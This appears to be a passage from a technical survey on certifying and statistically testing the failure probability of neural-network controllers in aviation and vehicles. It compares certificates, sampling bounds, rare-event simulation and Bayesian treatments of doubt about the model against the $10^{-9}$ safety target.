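The lowest bounds on failure probability come from models with small, bounded noise. By contrast, Casablanca and colleagues use normally distributed noise in their model of a car that a neural network steers past another vehicle, with three state variables for position and heading. After 94 minutes of computation, their software certified that the car stays safe for five steps with a probability of at least 0.54, which bounds the failure probability at 0.46. In simulations from selected starting states, their test systems stayed safe roughly 95% to 100% of the time, so much of the 0.46 is probably due to the method rather than the car.

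Even this result covers less than the term "overtaking manoeuvre" might suggest. The other vehicle starts at least 37 units ahead of the car, so the car must average at least 7.4 units per step to reach that position within the five steps. The 0.54 figure also applies to a model that the software estimated from 1,000 sampled transitions, not to the car's actual equations.

Cao and colleagues compare several kinds of certificate, including the reach-avoid supermartingale. They use neural networks as certificates, but their test systems have no neural controllers, so their results concern the methods of proof. In one test, a linear system with bounded noise starts just outside its target. The equations imply that every run reaches the target within two steps, so the true probability of success is 1. Using a small network, the reach-avoid supermartingale method proved a probability of at least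 0.6 but failed to prove 0.8. With a somewhat larger network, it proved 0.8, the highest value they tested.

On two other systems, the search for neural certificates failed completely, although polynomial certificates proved success probabilities of up to 0.65 and 0.90. Cao and colleagues limited the neural search to ten rounds for demonstration, so a longer search might have done better. They note that the search is sensitive to the network's design and that they don't know how to adjust it to ensure success.

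Their theoretical analysis suggests that the weakness is mainly in the search and the checking. For a single starting state, two of the certificate types can in principle prove any probability strictly below the true one. For at least one of them, it is not known whether this also holds for a whole set of starting states. So an engineer usually can't tell from a low certified value whether the controller is poor or the search failed.

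### Finite abstractions

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a finite abstraction instead of searching for a certificate. The method divides the state space into cells and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another. An algorithm then works backwards from the horizon to find the highest failure probability that these bounds allow.

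Each cell contains many states with different futures, and the algorithm has to assume the worst of them at every step, which inflates the bound. Suppose this adds $10^{-4}$ to the failure probability per step. After 100 steps, the bound is about 0.01 even if the real system never fails. For the bound to stay below $10^{-9}$ over an hour at ten steps per second, the added error would have to be less than $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per step. Smaller cells reduce the error, but the number of cells rises quickly with the number of state variables.

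### Collision avoidance and taxiing

Some of the best-known test cases for neural network verification come from aviation, but the main results are not failure probabilities. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when and how to turn. Engineers compressed a large table of its decisions into 45 small neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of individual networks, for example that most of them never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers a single decision, so it does not rule out a collision after a series of individually reasonable ones.

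Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop and found starting positions from which the aircraft collide, even under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. These counterexamples show that the system can fail, but determining how often it would fail in service would require a distribution over encounters.

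The main obstacle for taxiing is the camera, because a plant model can describe the aircraft's position but no simple equation turns that position into an image. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position. They joined it to the controller and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the second network can generate. The proof does not cover real images outside that range, which might include ones with unusual shadows or a wet surface.

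Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network of a similar taxiing system with a table of error frequencies measured on a set of test images. They then used a model checker to calculate the probability of failure. The result depends on how well the test images represent those the camera will capture in operation.

### The gap to $10^{-9}$

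The table lists the highest values that Badings et al. and Casablanca et al. certified for neural controllers. Where a model includes a time step, its definition gives the step as a number without a unit.

| System | Source | State variables | Noise | Horizon | Certified failure bound | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, both versions | Badings and colleagues | 2 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-6}$ | Not stated |
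| Pendulum | Badings and colleagues | 2 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-6}$ | 0.05, no unit |
| Obstacle avoidance | Badings and colleagues | 2 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-6}$ | Not stated |
| Three integrators | Badings and colleagues | 3 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-6}$ | Not stated |
| Planar robot | Badings and colleagues | 3 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-4}$ | 0.2, no unit |
| Drone | Badings and colleagues | 4 | Bounded | Unlimited | $10^{-4}$, for 5 of 10 seeds | 0.5, no unit |
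| Overtaking car | Casablanca and colleagues | 3 | Normal | 5 steps | 0.46, for a model learned from data | Not stated |

None of these results can be converted into a failure rate per hour, because the car's horizon has no duration in seconds and the other claims have no time limit. The gap between these results and the safety targets therefore depends on an assumption about use. Suppose that each task takes 10 seconds, like an episode in the running example, and that a failure would be catastrophic on a large aeroplane.

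In continuous operation, a bound of $10^{-6}$ per episode allows $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per hour, which is 360,000 times the objective of $10^{-9}$. If the controller performs the task once per two-hour flight, the bound allows $5 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per flight hour, or 500 times the objective. The planar robot and the drone have bounds of $10^{-4}$, which allow 36 million times the objective in continuous operation and 50,000 times with one task per flight.

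Research might remove the factor of 500 on the existing tasks in much less than a few years. With logarithms, the level the certificate must reach rises only from 14 to 20 for a single use per flight, and to 27 for continuous operation. Run times barely increased between 0.8 and 0.999999, so the same program might well certify these stricter levels for the pendulum if its arithmetic is precise enough. But this would not make the pendulum any safer, and we would learn little from it about an aircraft.

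The number of state variables is a more serious obstacle. Badings and colleagues start with 90,000 cells for the first linear task and about 1.3 million for the drone, before the verifier refines any of them. A standard model of a rigid aircraft has 12 state variables, for its position, orientation and the corresponding velocities. Even if each variable's range were divided into only ten intervals, the verifier would have to check a trillion cells, each far coarser than those it used for the drone.

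## What does a confidence level add when the bound comes from samples?

Sampling avoids the trillion cells. The number of samples needed for a guarantee does not depend directly on the number of state variables, so the same test works for a pendulum and a whole aircraft. But the claim then includes a second probability, because an unlucky sample can make a bad controller look good.

Let $q$ be the true failure probability per episode and $p$ the bound that a procedure calculates from a sample $S$. The procedure has confidence $1-\delta$ if

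$$P_S(q \le p) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The confidence level is a probability over the draw of the sample, which happens once, before anyone uses the controller, while the failure probability $q$ applies to the episodes that follow.

"99.9% confident of 99% safety" is a much weaker claim than 99.9% safety. Over 10,000 episodes, a controller that is 99.9% safe fails 10 times on average. A controller that just meets the 99% bound fails 100 times on average, and a higher confidence level would not change that. The 99.9% confidence means that if a thousand teams each applied the procedure to a fresh sample, on average at most one would report a false bound.

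### The zero-failure rule

The simplest sample-based bound comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a controller completes $n$ independent episodes without failure. If its true failure probability were above $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be below $(1-p)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

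For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the exact answer is 688 episodes. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the same rule for the targets in IEC 61508. To support a probability of failure on demand below $10^{-x}$, a function needs $3 \times 10^x$ demands without failure for 95% confidence and $4.6 \times 10^x$ for 99%. The factors 3 and 4.6 are the natural logarithms of 20 and 100. The same numbers apply to hours of continuous operation.

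The table shows the approximate number of failure-free episodes needed for each bound. The last column shows how long the test takes at 99.9% confidence if one controller runs 10-second episodes in real time without a break.

| Bound per episode | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | Confidence $1-10^{-9}$ | Duration at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 300 | 690 | 2,100 | 1.9 hours |
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 6,900 | 21,000 | 19 hours |
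| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 69,000 | 210,000 | 8 days |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 690,000 | 2.1 million | 80 days |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 6.9 million | 21 million | 2.2 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 69 million | 210 million | 22 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 690 million | 2.1 billion | 220 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 21 billion | 2,200 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to $1-10^{-9}$ makes a false bound 50 million times less likely but takes only seven times as many episodes. If $p$ is the bound on the failure probability, each further batch of $2.3/p$ failure-free episodes cuts to a tenth the chance that a controller with failure probability $p$ would have got this far without failing. Halving the bound, however, doubles the number of episodes needed, because a controller that fails half as often takes twice as many episodes, on average, to fail.

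A test with one failure can still support the same bound, but it needs more episodes. At 95% confidence, a bound of $p$ takes about $4.7/p$ episodes with one failure, instead of $3/p$ with none, and the testers must decide in advance how many episodes to run. If they instead retrain the controller after every failed test and test again, the stated confidence no longer applies to the whole campaign. For example, if they test 20 inadequate controllers in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

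### What the test episodes must have in common with operation

If a network's weights are fixed, the only randomness comes from its inputs. Pai therefore defines the network's failure probability as the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong, which depends on where and how the network is used.

Ladkin therefore insists that inputs must have the same distribution in the test and in later use. He gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records the developer supplies contain no such episodes. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even if every other input is as common as before.

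The testers must also detect every failure, including those that another fault hides. And the episodes must be independent, which is harder to arrange for software that runs continuously. Ladkin considers an operating system with about $10^8$ failure-free hours in its logs. This is apparently more than enough for SIL 3, but the hours aren't independent, because the system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. The independent unit is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and probably no two runs have had exactly the same sequence of inputs. Ladkin concludes that establishing an operating system's reliability in this way looks close to infeasible. It is more realistic for a protection function that returns to a defined initial state after each use.

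A neural controller without internal memory is closer to the protection function, but the plant it controls still keeps its position and momentum from one episode to the next. Testers therefore need to draw a new starting state for each episode.

### A fixed controller, a learned controller and an assessor's belief

The same confidence level supports different conclusions depending on what was fixed before the sampling began.

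If the controller was fixed, its failure probability $q$ is a constant, so any particular bound on it is either true or false. The bound varies from sample to sample. At 99.9% confidence, 688 episodes without a failure give a bound of 0.01, and one failure in 688 gives about 0.013.

If designers use the sample to train the controller, the failure probability also depends on the sample, and we can write it as $q(S)$. With probability at most $\delta$, the sample leads to a false bound, and in the worst case the controller then always fails. Otherwise it fails with probability at most $p$. Therefore

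$$P(\text{the next episode fails}) = E_S[q(S)] \le p + \delta.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the total $p + \delta$ is 0.011. It covers the whole process of collecting data, training a controller and running it once. For the total to be $10^{-9}$, both $p$ and $\delta$ have to be below $10^{-9}$.

The failures that $p$ allows can be spread over many flights, but an unlucky sample affects every flight of every aircraft that carries the resulting network, and flying more does not average it out.

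Designers also can't apply the zero-failure rule to the episodes they trained on, because the network may have learned to handle those particular episodes. They need fresh episodes or a rule that accounts for using the same episodes to choose the controller. If they pick one of $K$ candidate controllers because it had no failures in $n$ episodes, the chance that any candidate with a failure probability above $p$ passes this test is at most $K(1-p)^n$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ takes about $\ln(K/\delta)/p$ episodes. With a million candidates, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 2,070 episodes, three times as many as for a single controller.

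An assessor usually wants to know how likely it is that this particular bound is true. The confidence calculation can't give that probability without a prior, the assessor's belief before the test, although Ladkin explains 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the property holds. Suppose every controller submitted for testing is either good and never fails, or bad and fails in 1.1% of episodes. A bad controller has a 0.05% chance of passing a test of 688 episodes without a failure. If half of all submitted controllers are bad, a controller that passes has a 0.05% chance of being bad. If 999 in 1,000 are bad, that chance is 33%, although the test and its confidence level are the same.

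### Certificates computed from samples

A certificate is also something that a program chooses to fit the data, often from infinitely many candidates. The scenario approach allows for this. The program adjusts $m$ numbers, such as the coefficients of a polynomial, to optimise some objective while satisfying a condition at each of $N$ random samples. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima, then

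$$N \ge \frac{2}{p}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right)$$

samples are enough. With confidence $1-\delta$, the solution then violates the condition on a new sample with probability at most $p$. Confidence is again cheap, but each adjustable number adds $2/p$ samples.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) use this result to compute barrier certificates in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $p$. They assume that the system's equations are known but the distribution of the disturbance is not. Their program finds a region inside the safe set such that no sampled disturbance takes the system out of the region. With the stated confidence, the system then has a probability of at least $1-p$ of being in the region after the next step,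 from every starting point in it.

Each successful step ends where the guarantee still applies, so we can multiply the per-step bounds, as with the episodes in the section on failure rates. The probability of staying in the region for $k$ steps is at least $(1-p)^k$. In one example with two state variables, Wu and colleagues certify a probability of at least 0.99 per step, and so at least 0.951 over five steps, with 99.9% confidence. Over 100 steps the bound is 0.37, and over an hour at ten steps per second it is practically zero.

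To guarantee a 0.99 probability of safety over 100 steps, the bound on failure probability per step must be about 0.0001. Certifying that bound with a degree-four polynomial in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, would take about 436,000 sampled disturbances. A target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ samples. Computing time also rises as the bound tightens, from 3.5 seconds for a bound of 0.5 per step to 463 seconds for 0.01.

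The confidence stays the same as the number of steps grows, because one sample supports the bound for all states in the region at once. Wu and colleagues call this a state-uniform guarantee. They also derive weaker, state-pointwise guarantees, in which each state separately has a 99.9% chance that the sample gives a true bound for it. The same sample could still give false bounds for a few states, and a run might reach those states, so Wu and colleagues don't extend the pointwise guarantees to several steps.

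The uniform method must tolerate every sampled disturbance, however rare, which may be impossible. For a simplified jet engine, it found no region even with a permitted failure probability of 0.99 per step. A method that limits only the average rise of the barrier function succeeded. It certified an allowance of 0.048 per step from samples, compared with 0.038 when the distribution was known, but the guarantee is pointwise and covers a single step. All the test systems follow polynomial equations, so the results don't show how well the methods would work for a neural controller.

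### When the equations are unknown too

Another paper from the group, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), also drops the assumption that the equations are known and uses only observed transitions from one state to the next. Its guarantee has three levels. In a typical result for a system with two state variables, 15,053 transitions are enough to establish, with confidence $1-10^{-6}$, that for at least 95% of the states in the safe set, the next step is safe with probability at least 0.95.

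Both 95% figures come from a single bound. The scenario approach limits the probability of a violation, averaged over random states and disturbances, to 0.0025. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of states can then have a violation probability above 5%, because otherwise the average would exceed $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$.

Observing several transitions from each state gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 states and one transition from each, the guaranteed safety probability for 80% of states is 0.80. With ten transitions from each, it rises to 0.96. Sampling the same state repeatedly requires a simulator or a machine that testers can return to that state.

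Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step. They concede that this does not make every trajectory safe, but argue that the guarantee very likely holds at the current state. That would follow if the system visited all parts of the safe set equally often. But a closed loop usually settles near a target, and if the target lies among the 5% of states exempt from the guarantee, the system may spend most of its time there. Even where the guarantee holds, a 0.95 probability of staying safe at each step gives a probability of only 0.006 of staying safe for 100 steps.

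They also warn against using one confidence level several times. They think *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* does this across several stages of inference and needs further justification. For example, if a finite abstraction contains 10,000 estimated transition probabilities, and each estimate has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 1%. The confidence in the final result is then 99% rather than 99.9999%.

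### Measuring a rate, and predicting the next run

When some failures are acceptable, testers may want to measure their frequency. Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency in $n$ independent trials lies within $t$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

In Pai's braking example, the sign detector's network may miss a sign in at most 10% of images. Measuring this miss rate to within 0.012 with 99.9% confidence takes 26,393 independent images. If the images come from sequences of 12, they show only about 2,200 signs, and images of the same sign are not independent. The detector as a whole may miss at most one sign in 5,000, and testing this requirement takes about 34,500 complete sequences without a miss.

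Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for very rare failures because the number of trials it requires grows as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the margin of error. Measuring a probability to within $10^{-9}$ would take nearly $4 \times 10^{18}$ trials. When failures are rare, the zero-failure rule needs far fewer trials because observing no failures is strong evidence that the failure probability is low.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for the next run without estimating any probability. Suppose engineers record the largest deviation from the runway centreline in each of 999 landings, and the largest overall is 6 metres. If the next landing comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 landings is equally likely to have the largest deviation. The probability that the next landing deviates by more than 6 metres is therefore at most 1 in 1,000.

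This figure averages over the 999 recorded landings as well as the next one, so it has no separate confidence level. A different set of 999 landings would have given a different maximum, and in 37% of such sets, if deviations vary continuously, the true probability of exceeding the maximum is higher than 1 in 1,000. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence in a bound for the 6-metre limit can claim only that the probability of exceeding it is at most about 7 in 1,000.

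The table compares the methods for a bound of 0.01 and, for those with a confidence level, 99.9% confidence. The two certificate methods choose a polynomial with 15 coefficients. One uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is and also works for non-convex problems.

| Method | Samples | What the 0.01 means | What the confidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test | 688 episodes | Average failure probability over starting states and noise | Drawing the test episodes |
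| Scenario approach | 4,382 disturbances | Violation probability in one step, from any state in the region | Drawing the disturbances |
| VC dimension | 66,353 disturbances | Violation probability in one step, from one given state | Drawing the disturbances |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 38,005 trials | Largest error in the measured frequency | Drawing the trials |
| Conformal prediction | 99 runs | Average over the recorded runs and the next one | No separate confidence |

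### Ten state variables and a confidence of $1-10^{-9}$

*Training with Hard Constraints* directly compares certificates with and without sampling. Its first method trains a certificate with a penalty that adds up the worst possible violation in every cell of the state space. When the penalty reaches zero, the certificate's conditions are proven to hold everywhere. This method certified a success probability of 0.95 for systems with up to five state variables, the largest of which took 342,000 cells and 32 hours. In separate experiments, the method trained neural controllers together with their certificates for systems with two or three state variables. One of these, a model of NASA's XV-15 tiltrotor moving from near-hover to forward flight, has a certified failure bound of 0.05.

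For systems with more variables, the paper uses the scenario approach. It draws up to a million random states and fixes all but the last layer of the certificate network. It then chooses the remaining weights to prove the highest possible success probability, subject to the conditions holding at every sampled state. For a system with ten variables, this took 94 seconds and returned a success probability of 0.999994 with confidence $1-10^{-9}$. (The systems with four or more variables are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process, not models of vehicles.)

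The result is that the certificate's conditions hold on all but at most 0.013% of the state space, as measured by the sampling distribution. This doesn't limit the failure probability to 0.000006, because the figure of 0.999994 is valid only if the conditions also hold on the remainder, as the paper clearly states.

An exception covering 0.013% of the states can still span a wide region in ten dimensions. If the states are sampled uniformly from a ten-dimensional box, a smaller box with 0.013% of its volume can be 41% as wide in every direction, compared with 1.1% in two dimensions. Every run might have to pass through the exempt region, and then no bound would apply to any of them.

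The $10^{-9}$ in the confidence level is the chance that a million sampled states are so unrepresentative that the exempt part is larger than 0.013%. It is unrelated to the aviation objective of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, since it has no unit of time and doesn't grow with the number of flights. By the paper's formula, only about a third more samples would reduce it to $10^{-18}$, without making the system any safer.

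### The limit on testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what such rules imply for testing real systems. They assume a required failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour, which gives a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours. One copy of the system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce their first failure. Demonstrating the requirement with 99.9% confidence would take about seven times as long.

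Finding and correcting faults doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli also consider tests that run faster than real time. If a system receives one input per month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs per second, so its tests can't save time this way. They conclude that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up trying to demonstrate them by experiment. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a paper the same year.

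These results concern the physical system, or at least the real software running at its normal speed. A small plant model runs much faster. A computer that simulates a million steps per second needs eight days to run the 6.9 billion 100-step episodes required for a bound of $10^{-9}$ per episode. The 1993 limit therefore doesn't rule out testing a neural controller this thoroughly against a simple model.

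### Rare-event simulation

Slower simulators need methods that get more information from each run. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures common, then corrects the estimate for the change. In the earlier cliff example, a vehicle starts 20 metres from the cliff and at each step moves one metre towards it with probability 0.3 or away from it with probability 0.7. It reaches the cliff before its target, 5 metres behind the start, with probability $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$, so ordinary simulation would produce about one failure in 23 million runs.

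Suppose the simulator swaps the two probabilities. About 98.6% of runs now end at the cliff. To correct for the swap, each step towards the cliff gets a weight of 3/7 and each step away gets a weight of 7/3. Every run that ends at the cliff has 20 more steps towards it than away from it, so its total weight is $(3/7)^{20} = 4.37 \times 10^{-8}$. Multiplying this weight by 0.986 gives the exact probability of reaching the cliff in the original system. A thousand runs with the swapped probabilities estimate it to within about 0.4%. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 1.6 trillion runs for the same precision.

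Splitting reaches the same goal without changing the probabilities. The simulator saves the state of each run that gets 5 metres closer to the cliff and starts many new runs from there. It repeats this at 10 and 15 metres. About 1.4% of runs complete each of the four stages, a fraction that a few thousand runs can measure well. The product of the four fractions is again $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$.

Neither method gives a proof, because the result is an estimate with statistical error. Importance sampling can also be badly misleading if the altered probabilities favour one way of failing and make another even rarer. The simulation may then never show the rarer failures, and the estimated failure probability can look precise while being far too low. The right alteration is obvious for the cliff, but finding it may take most of the effort for a neural controller with unexpected weaknesses.

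Both methods also assume that the model's probabilities are correct. If the real vehicle moves towards the cliff with probability 0.33 instead of 0.3, its failure probability is $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$, about 16 times the simulated value. No number of additional simulation runs would reveal the difference.

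## How much of the claim survives doubt about the model?

Like a simulation, a proof can give the wrong failure probability when the model is wrong. In the cliff example, raising the probability of a step towards the cliff from 0.3 to 0.33 makes the true failure probability 12 times higher than the tighter of the two certified bounds. An assessor can't tell from the proof which step probability is right.

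### Adding the doubt to the bound

Model doubt is the assessor's probability that the assumptions behind a certificate are false in operation. Let $t$ be the probability that they are true, so that the model doubt is $1-t$, and let $p$ be the certified failure bound. If nobody knows how the system behaves when the assumptions are false, the assessor has to allow for certain failure in that case. The formula for total probability then gives

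$$P(\text{failure}) \le t\,p + (1-t) \le p + (1-t).$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the limit on the failure probability is about 0.01. Proving a smaller $p$ hardly helps, since the limit would still be about 0.01 with $p = 10^{-9}$. In the running example, where $p$ is 0.01, the same doubt about the model raises the limit to just under 0.02.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derive this limit for an expert who is fairly sure that some software meets a target. Their example is the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor. The original target was a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it, and the regulators eventually accepted $10^{-3}$. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable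 confidence in $10^{-4}$ made it safe to treat $10^{-3}$ as the true value. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in $10^{-4}$.

The same issue arises in physics. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), on the risks of particle experiments, argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider at something like one in 10 or one in 100, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk.

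Some critics objected that such reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can disprove every risk. But people have dropped a great many pencils, and that experience limits how large the risk can be, whether or not any theory of how pencils behave is correct. Many failure-free episodes likewise provide evidence for a controller's safety that doesn't depend on the plant model.

A 1% doubt about the model differs from a 1% failure rate because a false assumption, like an unlucky sample, can affect every aircraft with the controller. If the failure probability per episode is at most $p = 10^{-6}$ when the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes is at most about 0.011. A controller that fails independently in 1% of episodes would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000.

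In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) apply this to avionics software. They argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults satisfies the verbal requirement that nobody expects a catastrophic failure during the life of the aircraft type. But if there could be a 10% chance that the software fails on 1% of flights, the expected failure probability is 0.001 per flight, which they think few people would accept.

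The choice between the two figures also affects where engineers spend their effort. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a fault tree in which software and a mechanical part with a failure rate of $10^{-2}$ back each other up, while a third part with a rate of $10^{-5}$ can cause the failure alone. If engineers enter an implausibly low rate for the software, the third part looks like the main problem. If they can justify only $10^{-2}$ for the software, the pair contributes $10^{-4}$ and deserves attention first. Engineers would be misled in the same way if they entered a certificate's $10^{-6}$ and left out a 1% doubt about the model.

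### What the doubt covers

| Assumption | How it can be false in operation |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The vehicle is heavier, or its brakes are weaker, than the equations allow |
| Noise | Strong gusts last for hours, but the model draws each one independently |
| Sensing | A dirty lens causes the same error in every image |
| Operating domain | Episodes start outside the permitted set, or on a kind of runway that the model leaves out |
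| Verifier | A programming or rounding error makes the checker accept a false certificate |
| Deployed controller | The aircraft's computer rounds differently from the one that ran the proof |

The total doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts, whether or not they are independent. Six doubts of 0.5% each can therefore total 3%.

The last two rows are easy to overlook because people tend to think a proof is beyond doubt. Proofs about neural networks usually concern exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in double precision if the computer works from left to right and rounds down.

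Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack verified networks. They searched efficiently for inputs that prove a verifier wrong about a trained network it had declared robust against small input changes. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gives false results. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, found only a few papers that accounted for floating-point arithmetic. More recent work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), addresses the problem directly.

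These attacks concern the robustness of single decisions, and nobody has shown that a published certificate for a closed loop is false for this reason. Rounding in the controller changes each action only slightly, so a designer can often account for it by adding a small disturbance to the plant model. Rounding in the verifier is more worrying because training stops as soon as the verifier accepts the certificate, so in some cells the conditions may hold only by a tiny margin.

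### The worst belief that fits the evidence

Failure-free operation should reduce the doubt. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the reduction, but it needs a prior, the assessor's earlier judgement of how likely each possible failure probability is. Few people can defend a whole distribution, so Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

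In the simplest case, the assessor believes with probability $t$ that the failure probability $q$ is negligible, which we can treat as zero. The remaining probability $1-t$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The controller then completes $n$ independent episodes without failure. Bayes' theorem weights every possible value of $q$ by $(1-q)^n$, the chance of such a record. The probability that the next episode fails is then

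$$\frac{(1-t)\,E[q(1-q)^n]}{t + (1-t)\,E[(1-q)^n]} \le \frac{1-t}{t}\,\max_q\, q(1-q)^n \le \frac{1-t}{t\,e\,n},$$

where the averages are over the unknown part of the prior and $e$ is 2.718. The maximum lies at $q = 1/(n+1)$. A controller with a much higher failure probability would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower failure probability poses little danger in the next episode.

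With $t = 0.9$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. Before the first episode, the bound from the same belief was 0.1. In the running example, 10,000 episodes take 28 hours.

The same formula works for hours of operation and a failure rate. With $t = 0.9$, an expected rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires about 41 million failure-free hours. The zero-failure rule requires 3 billion, but its result is a bound on the rate at 95% confidence rather than an expected rate. A fleet of 5,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 2.7 years to reach 41 million hours, and it would be carrying passengers before anyone had shown that it met the objective.

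Strigini and Povyakalo also calculate the worst case for longer periods. If a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without failure, and the initial belief that the system had no faults was 0.5, the probability of another failure-free year is above 80%. With an initial belief of 0.9, it is above 95%. As the future period gets longer, the guaranteed probability falls towards the initial belief.

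### When the certified bound is not negligible

A certificate usually supports a weaker belief, namely that $q$ is at most $p$. The worst prior then puts the whole probability $t$ exactly at $p$. We can subtract $p$ from the expected failure probability and apply the same argument to the rest, which gives

$$P(\text{next episode fails}) \le p + \frac{1-t}{t\,e\,n}.$$

The formula adds the remaining doubt to the certified bound, and its results agree closely with the exact values. When the expert is 99% confident that a target of 0.0005 is met, Bishop and colleagues calculate an exact value of 0.000573 after 50 failure-free demands, and the formula gives 0.000574.

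| Failure-free episodes | $p = 10^{-6}$, doubt 1% | $p = 10^{-6}$, doubt 10% | $p = 0.01$, doubt 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| 1 million | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |

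A 1% doubt about the model removes nearly all the value of a $10^{-6}$ certificate before operation begins, but 10,000 failure-free episodes restore most of it. In the running example, though, the evidence soon stops helping. After the same number of failure-free episodes, the zero-failure rule alone supports a bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, so an assessor who relied only on the certificate and this formula would be worse off than one who had never seen the certificate.

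Bishop and colleagues regard this floor as too conservative, because most experts would take long failure-free operation as evidence of a very low failure probability, even if they had only stated a belief about $p$. One remedy is for the expert to state a second belief about a lower value, but experts are poor at estimating such small probabilities. The other is to assign some probability to the system being unable to fail at all. If the expert in their example sets that probability at 0.9, the result after 1,000 demands falls from 0.000504 to 0.000032.

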